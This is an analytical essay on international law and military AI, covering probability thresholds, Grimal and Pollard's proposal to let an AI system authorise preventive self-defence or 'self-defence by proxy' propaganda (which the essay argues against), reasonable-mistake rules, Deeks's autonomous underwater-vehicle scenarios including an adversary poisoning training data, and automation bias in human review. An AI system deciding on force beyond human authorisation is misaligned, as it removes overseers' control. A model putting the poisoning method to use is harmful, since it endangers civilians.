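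Governments also tend to avoid percentages. American rules of engagement require a commander to consider all the known facts, but don't specify how sure the commander must be.

Alexander (2018), in *The Need to Attend to Probabilities*, considers what a person must believe, and how strongly, to use force without blame, given that no defender can be certain. He uses the case of someone defending a third person because fear might excuse a person defending himself. This case fits machines fairly well, since software feels no fear and its designers choose its threshold in advance.

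### The value judgment inside a cut-off

Any system that turns a probability into a recommendation contains a threshold, even if nobody has discussed it. A threshold of *t* implies the judgment that a mistaken strike is *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a missed attack. At 95%, a mistaken strike counts as 19 times as bad. At 50%, the two errors count equally, and at 10%, a missed attack counts as nine times as bad.

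An engineer might lower the cut-off to catch more attacks, or raise it because crews complain about false alarms. Raising it from 45% to 89% makes a mistaken strike count more than nine times as heavily as before. Although such changes would look technical, engineers have no authority to make that decision for a state. They can calculate how many errors of each kind a cut-off will produce, and the government can then choose the cut-off and take responsibility for it.

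Roscini reports that Lavender apparently produced false positives in 10% of cases during its test phase and that Israel then deployed it with limited human supervision. The test alone can't establish whether a 10% error rate is acceptable, because that depends on what happens after a false positive. Such an error may waste an hour of work if an analyst checks the result, but it may kill a family if an aircraft drops a bomb.

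### The case for acting on early forecasts

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus Ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) argue that better prediction should change the law. They would let future "embodied" AI, meaning advanced AI built into a robot, authorise self-defence against grave threats that are not imminent. They call such action pre-emptive, but most lawyers would call it preventive.

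Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI will reveal attacks earlier. In 2021 an American general described experiments in which AI helped planners to predict an opponent's actions days ahead. Grimal and Pollard expect later systems to look years ahead and, like a chess engine, to work through every move and countermove.
2. The present law makes a defender wait too long. Once nuclear missiles are in the air there may be nothing left to defend, so any response resembles retaliation.
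3. Earlier action will often do less harm. Removing a future aggressor through propaganda may kill fewer people than bombing his country after he attacks. The system would also count the damage left after a war and the difficulty of repairing it.
4. Early action can still be a last resort. A system that in 2021 foresaw an attack in 2029 would apply the test of necessity to the circumstances of 2029. Having calculated every alternative, it would already know that none would work.
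5. Force against a threat that is not imminent should therefore be lawful if the system has verified the threat, found that action is a last resort, and chosen a military target without excessive harm to civilians.

Grimal and Pollard illustrate this with two imaginary nuclear powers. Hegemone has spent 15 years building up its forces, calls Europa an enemy, has launched cyber attacks against it and is massing troops on a nearby island for what it describes as an exercise. They accept that Europa may not use force under the present law. But if Europa's AI calculated that an attack on the country's vital centres had become inevitable without further action, they would let the system act, perhaps even ten years before the attack.

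The action they have in mind is mostly indirect. They propose "self-defence by proxy", in which a state spreads messages intended to make other people use force against its enemy. They leave largely open whether the system should also be able to order a direct attack if no other reasonable course remained.

The second premise is the strongest, and supporters of the last-window test also accept it. The third is true only if the attack was really coming. Suppose an early strike would kill 1,000 people and a war would kill 10,000. If the strike is certain to prevent the war, it reduces expected deaths whenever the chance of war exceeds 10%. When the chance is just above 10%, nearly nine in ten such strikes would kill 1,000 people in a state that was never going to attack.

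The fourth premise assumes knowledge that defenders usually lack. Allhoff makes a similar argument about domestic law, without AI. He asks why an attack should also have to be imminent if force is the only way to stop it. This is a good question when everybody knows that force is the only way. In practice, nobody has this knowledge far in advance, and the closeness of the attack is some of the best evidence that force is the only way.

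### A forecast is not certainty

Dinstein wrote that a state cannot base self-defence merely on "speculations, assumptions, expectations or fear". Grimal and Pollard quote him and attribute such caution to a reluctance to stretch the idea of imminence. Roscini considers any forecast only a probability and points to the limits of Grimal and Pollard's comparison with chess. Unlike a chess game, which has two players and a fixed set of legal moves, a crisis can involve any number of participants, who may do things that no programmer listed.

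Small errors also accumulate over long periods. If an attack in 2029 depends on eight yearly decisions by the enemy, and a model predicts each with 90% accuracy, the chance that it predicts all eight correctly is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The enemy may also try to mislead the model. Grimal and Pollard acknowledge that if both sides had such systems, each might try to bluff the other, which could make both systems useless.

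Roscini compares the proposal to Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which police arrest people who have not yet broken any law. A state that might attack in ten years has likewise not yet breached the ban on force, unless it has already done so by making threats. Grimal and Pollard partly allow for this by requiring the system to identify an unlawful threat before acting.

They also concede that current AI falls well short of what their test needs, and object to judging future systems by old failures such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983. That objection is fair up to a point. The mistakes of today's models cannot refute a claim about much better ones, so objections that would still apply to a far more accurate machine are more important.

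### More warning, more alternatives

One such objection is Roscini's point that an early warning leaves more time for peaceful measures. He quotes the legal scholar Chris O'Meara, who expects a state to face more pressure to seek a peaceful solution the more time it has before the attack.

Suppose each year brings a 20% chance of ending the danger through negotiation, deterrence or a change of government. Over eight years, the chance that the danger ends in one of these ways is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. A state that strikes in the first year gives up that chance.

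Grimal and Pollard could reply that their system would have considered every peaceful measure and found that none would work. But they describe the attack as inevitable "without further action", which leaves open whether that action must involve force. In their own example, Europa could act peacefully by sending truthful messages that remind the island's government of its friendly history with Europa and of the danger of hosting Hegemone's troops. Grimal and Pollard accept that such campaigns generally fall outside the ban on force, so Europa would not need a wider right of self-defence to run one.

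### Too few attacks to check the forecasts

A government would also need evidence that the forecasts were reliable, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of reliability when attacks are rare. If one state attacks another once in a century, a model that predicts peace every year will be right 99% of the time and will miss the only attack.

Counting successful warnings is more informative, but it takes many of them. Suppose a model has issued five warnings and an attack followed each one. A model whose warnings are right only 55% of the time would have about a 5% chance of achieving that record. Ruling out a true rate below 90% with the same confidence would take 29 correct warnings in a row. Armed attacks between any particular pair of states are too few and too varied to provide such a test.

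Deeks and colleagues ask whether a state should require an algorithm to match human judgment or exceed it. Either comparison needs a record of how often human analysts have been right, but that record is limited because there have been few attacks.

Acting on the warnings would make the shortage worse. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study the Pentagon released, notes that heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it was real. Europa could check only the forecasts it had decided not to act on, which would probably be the ones it had found least convincing.

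## Reasonable belief: when a commander or a state may rely on a machine

A state that acts on warnings will eventually use force against someone who was not going to attack. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake breaches the law. If only the facts count, a good machine makes mistakes rarer but provides no defence when it is wrong. If a reasonable belief is enough, a state that relied on a carefully tested machine may have acted lawfully.

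### When no attack was coming

The argument for judging by the facts starts with the text of Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" and does not mention belief. The rules on state responsibility drafted by the UN's International Law Commission can be read the same way, because under them self-defence makes an otherwise wrongful act lawful only if the self-defence was itself lawful. On this view, known as strict liability, a state that fires at a harmless aircraft breaches the law however careful it was. The ICJ's description of necessity as "strict and objective" gives this view some support, although the Court did not rule on honest mistakes.

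Governments have sometimes leaned the other way. After the *Vincennes* shot down Flight 655, the United States suggested that a mistake about whether an attack was under way might not make a state legally responsible. Argentina, Brazil, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan seemed to agree. Marko Milanovic, who has studied the question more closely than most, tentatively derives a narrow exception:

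A state that uses force by mistake does not breach the law if (i) it honestly believed that it had to defend itself, (ii) its belief was objectively reasonable, and (iii) it was reacting on the spot, with no moment for deliberation.

The last condition comes from Webster's letter about the *Caroline*. A captain with two minutes to decide might satisfy it, but a government that spent weeks planning to bomb a weapons programme would not.

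The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 restatement by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, is more permissive. It requires "a reasonable determination" that an attack has occurred or is about to. Whether the determination is reasonable depends on the information available at the time. The manual does not limit this standard to split-second reactions.

Strict liability is also awkward to combine with anticipatory self-defence. If a strike prevents the expected attack, a court applying strict liability must work out whether the attack would have come. Under the Tallinn test, it need only assess the evidence the defender had. This is a good reason for anyone who accepts anticipatory self-defence to prefer the Tallinn test, but a lawyer who rejects anticipatory self-defence could reply that the difficulty is another reason to wait for the attack.

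RMLNLU Law Review's *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) recommends strict liability after Iran's destruction of the Ukrainian airliner. One advantage is that victims would not have to prove what happened inside a foreign military. However, the case does not really test whether the law should excuse reasonable mistakes, because that defence would probably have failed anyway. On Iran's own account, the crew had failed to realign its radar and then fired without approval.

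The law of armed conflict raises a similar question about individual strikes, and most lawyers answer it by asking what a reasonable commander would have done. But that test may be incomplete. Hathaway and Khan (2024) argue in *“Mistakes” In War* that the law also holds states responsible for preventing certain mistakes.

### Intention and causation

Machines can also use force that nobody intended. Most writers on Article 2(4) think a state breaches the ban on force only if it intends to use force, and those who have studied the question closely usually add that it must intend to use force against the state it hits. On the stricter view, if a drone sent to attack a target in one country accidentally struck a neighbouring country, the neighbour could not complain of a breach.

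Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that intention and negligence are both irrelevant to whether a state has breached the ban on force. His main example is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which relied on an outdated map. Other scholars point out that China did not accuse the United States of breaching the ban, and infer that this was because the United States had no hostile intent. Buchan answers that China complained of an attack and held NATO responsible "[w]hether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq supported China and called the bombing a violation of the UN Charter. He admits that none of the three states cited the ban specifically, so the episode is weak evidence for either side.

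His practical argument is stronger. A victim can rarely prove what a foreign government intended, and AI systems sometimes do things their owners did not intend. If the law required intention, a state could deploy an unpredictable system and escape responsibility for the system's actions.

A state bears this responsibility only for harm it causes. Buchan defines a state as causing harm if the harm would not have happened without its conduct and a reasonable state would have foreseen it in the ordinary course of events. Test results could therefore count against the state that commissioned them. American ships challenged 150 aircraft in the month before the *Vincennes* fired. If a system wrongly fired in 1% of such encounters, the chance of at least one mistake in a month would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. A navy that had measured that error rate could hardly call a mistaken firing unforeseeable.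 Under the reasonable-mistake rule, the same measurements might help the navy by showing how carefully it had tested the system.

Buchan's argument has limited bearing on self-defence, because a captain who fires at an airliner believing it to be a fighter still intends to use force. The ban on force therefore applies, and the dispute is about whether self-defence excuses the shot. Iran argued in its case over Flight 655 that even a genuine misidentification would not have made the shooting "any less unlawful".

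### What the victim may do

Katie Johnston considers the attacker's use of machines in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). The definition of an armed attack depends on scale and effects and does not require fault or intention. Johnston concludes that it makes no difference whether a human or a machine started the attack, or whether either was mistaken. She would leave the law on resorting to force as it is and let other rules deal with AI, especially those that determine which acts count as a state's own.

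A state may therefore have suffered an armed attack when a faulty machine sinks its warships, just as if an admiral had ordered the sinking. It may still strike back only if force is necessary. If the other government apologises at once, explains the fault and switches the system off, there is probably nothing left to defend against. A decision aid should likewise assess first whether there was an armed attack and then whether force is necessary, and evidence of a malfunction should greatly change only the second assessment.

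Johnston's position is hard to reconcile with a rule that makes reasonable mistakes lawful. A state ordinarily has no right of self-defence against lawful force, so the victim of a reasonable mistake could lose its right to defend itself while still under attack. Lawyers could avoid this by treating the mistake as an excuse, which would spare the attacking state blame without taking away the victim's rights.

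### Three fleets of underwater vehicles

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, has applied these ideas to armed underwater vehicles that fire without human approval. Her baseline is that a state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, and she tests it on three imaginary fleets.

In the first case, State A runs the military's standard tests on its vehicles and sends them to sea indefinitely, to launch missiles if they detect an attack. Two of State B's warships pass peacefully through A's waters, as the law of the sea allows. The vehicles mistakenly identify this as an imminent attack and sink both ships. A has plainly broken the law under strict liability, but may not have under the reasonableness standard if it took reasonable precautions and can prove it. Deeks puts the burden of proof on A, which has the records, and adds that A may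 have to pay for the damage even if the mistake was reasonable. She would expect a reasonable state to deactivate the whole fleet and test it again.

In the second case, State B secretly corrupts the data that A uses to train its vehicles. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers for a warship of State C, then fire on it and on a naval centre in C's territory. If B corrupted the data before A finished testing, A is probably responsible, because reasonable security and testing should have caught it. If B hacked the vehicles later, despite reasonable security, A could argue that it met the standard of care or plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made compliance impossible. The *force majeure* plea fails if A assumed the risk, and some lawyers would say that A did so by choosing autonomous weapons. B's responsibility for the attack on C depends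 on whether it could foresee that corrupted vehicles might fire.

C has the most urgent decision. It has seen A's missiles hit a ship and a base, and only A's word and computer logs can show that B was behind them. Deeks thinks A should contact C immediately and may need to share those logs. *Scenario 21*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, poses the same problem without autonomous weapons. In it, one state disguises its cyber operation as the work of a third country, the victim retaliates against that country, and lawyers must decide whether the deception excuses the victim.

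In Deeks's last case, nothing malfunctions in the ordinary sense. A's vehicles meet B's just outside A's waters and approach to examine them with sonar. B's vehicles are trained to jam sonar. A's are trained to fire warning shots at the source of any jamming, and B's are trained to fire missiles at anything that shoots towards them. A's vehicles are sunk within four moves, each of which follows a rule that might have looked sensible to its designers.

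Deeks criticises A for treating jamming as hostile and for going straight to warning shots, which another machine may not recognise as warnings. She finds B harder to judge, but concludes that both states probably acted unreasonably because they failed to foresee that their vehicles might escalate in this way. She writes that such an encounter might have been rare enough in 2015 to excuse them, but is no longer.

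She concludes from all three cases that standard testing is not enough. She argues that a state should also demand very high confidence in the system's performance, hire friendly hackers to attack it, and test it against a rival AI system before deployment. She thinks a reasonable state would already take these steps. If other states disagree, she proposes a higher "abundance of caution" standard that would require them. She calls her conclusions tentative because there is very little practice to rely on. She gives no figure for "very high" confidence.

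Another argument supports her extra checks. When an autonomous vehicle fires, nobody holds any belief about the target, so the only human belief to judge is the earlier one that the vehicle would work. Milanovic's exception protects people who had no time to think, but the officials who approved the fleet had years. If they rely on that exception, they should at least have to show that they used the time well.

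### What makes reliance reasonable

Unlike an official who deploys a fleet, a captain can still refuse an aid's advice. Whether it is reasonable to follow that advice depends partly on how often the aid is wrong in conditions like the present ones. A low error rate in open ocean is weak evidence of how the aid will perform in a crowded strait. Buchan calls this weakness brittleness, meaning that a system trained in one environment may behave unexpectedly in another.

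A system can pass every test and still make regular mistakes in use. A system with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a mistake. A navy with 300 clean results can therefore be fairly confident only that the error rate is below 1%. With 150 encounters a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean one or two mistakes a month. Deeks found little public information about the confidence level states require when they review new weapons.

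The captain also needs reasons that the crew can check. If a system reports that an aircraft is descending, using a military code and not replying, the crew can check each claim. On the *Vincennes*, the recorded altitude would have shown that the aircraft was not descending. But if the stated reasons do not reflect what the system actually used, they may make a bad recommendation more convincing.

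Who has to be reasonable depends on how much time there is to check the machine's output. A minister with a week can ask analysts to look for the strongest evidence against the forecast, and would be careless not to. The captain can do little more in 20 seconds than notice an obvious contradiction, so most of the responsibility falls on whoever tested the system, chose its settings and ordered the crew to use it in that area.

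A state that cannot recall a system needs stronger evidence before deploying it, because the ability to stop a system matters most after its first error. A ship's crew can switch off an automatic gun, but the underwater vehicles Deeks describes stay at sea indefinitely. Underwater communication is slow and unreliable, so their owner might learn of one mistake only after they had made several. Deeks also counts the lack of a self-neutralising mechanism against a state whose vehicles are hacked.

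### How people respond to a machine's advice

All of this assumes that the person in charge actually checks. Buchan warns that an operator who has time to intervene may defer to the machine anyway, and experiments have repeatedly found this automation bias.

In a classic 1999 study, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that usually gave correct prompts. When the computer failed to mention an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those working without it. When the computer made a wrong recommendation, students who had it followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although the gauges were always right.

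In a military task run by Colin Holbrook and colleagues in 2024, participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then had to say whether an unmarked image from the series had been an enemy or a civilian, and whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave a random opinion, after which they could change their minds. In the larger of two experiments, people reversed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases where the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from roughly 70% to 50%. Taking a second opinion is sensible when one is unsure, but these participants had no evidence that the robot was reliable.

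Training people to use AI may protect them from its errors less than one would hope. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, and the others scored 85%. All the doctors were free to ignore the advice and consult other sources.

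Familiarity with AI has a more complicated effect on trust. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. An introductory course could therefore make a crew more trusting of AI.

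None of these experiments tested serving officers on a real watch, so their percentages cannot be applied directly to a warship's crew. But they give a state good reason to test its own crews. In a drill, instructors could plant wrong recommendations and record how many the crew rejects. If the crew rejects a third of them, human review removes a third of the machine's errors, and the state should not describe it as removing them all.

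### A rule that permits and a rule that only withholds

How much automation bias matters also depends on how the rule is used. It can serve as permission, so that a crew may fire whenever the machine indicates that the conditions are met, or as a check, like Arkin's governor, that can only withhold or delay a shot people already want to take.

Suppose a crew meets 1,000 suspicious craft, of which 10 are real attackers. Relying on its own judgment, it fires on 9 of the attackers and 20 of the 990 harmless craft. A machine finds the conditions for force met for 95% of attackers and 10% of harmless craft, and its errors are independent of the crew's. The average results are:

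| How the crew uses the machine | Attackers fired on, out of 10 | Harmless craft fired on, out of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9 | 20 |
| As permission: fires if either the crew or the machine judges the craft hostile | 9.95 | 117 |
| As a check: fires only if both do | 8.55 | 2 |
| As a check in name only: fires whenever the machine raises no objection | 9.5 | 99 |

Treating the machine's output as permission to fire catches almost every attacker but adds about 97 mistaken shootings. If the crew instead uses it to check their own decisions to fire, it prevents 18 of their 20 mistakes.

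The check also raises the average number of attackers the crew misses from 1 to 1.45, and the extra misses come from attacks that the crew had correctly recognised. A captain could be allowed to override the check once a weapon is in the air, when imminence is no longer in question, but if captains override it every time, the check has no effect. A delay is often a better compromise than a veto. A machine that held fire for ten seconds and displayed the recorded altitude might have been enough on the *Vincennes*, but the same ten seconds would use up half the time available against a supersonic missile.

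The last row shows the effect of automation bias. The crew stops judging for itself and treats a cleared check as approval. It then fires on 99 harmless craft, almost five times as many as it would have without the machine. The software is the same as in the row above, where the check was safe only because the crew also used its own judgment.

Designers can reduce this risk by requiring the crew to record its own reasons before it sees the result, and by having the screen display "no objection found" instead of "clear to fire". The wording also matters if a government later presents the result to the Security Council as evidence that its belief was reasonable. If the machine checked only for civil air routes and distress calls, the result shows only that it found neither.

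The figures for the working check also depend on the machine's errors being independent of the crew's. A machine that relies on the same signs as the crew will prevent far fewer than 18 mistakes, so a good check should use evidence that the crew tends to overlook.

### Current policy on human judgment

International policy is still very general. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which affirms that international law, including the Charter, applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, but does not specify when a state may rely on it. A follow-up in 2025 provided for informal talks in Geneva. Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulas for the human role, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

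The US Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human ..." about using force. It also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software, and appropriate care from operators. Breaking Defense reported that it does not ban any particular weapon.

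"Appropriate" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so its content depends on the case. It can mean different things for a missile defence system and a patrol, but it does not settle whether an officer who approves a shot after two seconds has exercised judgment.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. It therefore appears not to cover software that only advises a president that an attack is imminent, even though a mistake by that software could start a war. It also appears not to cover a program that automatically responds to a cyber attack, where the pressure to act without waiting for a person is especially strong.

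On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the directive within 90 days. According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, the aims include eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and adapting commercial and open-source AI for military use. By early December, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for using the update to tighten definitions, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

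Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved in a different direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The bill would also require systems that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The wording is mostly familiar, but once it was in a statute only Congress could change it, while the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the Senate's efforts but find important gaps in the protection of civilians. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting.

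Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Shorter testing would carry a legal risk as well as a practical one, because if a mistaken shot is lawful only when the state's reliance on its system was reasonable, test results are the main evidence a government could offer.
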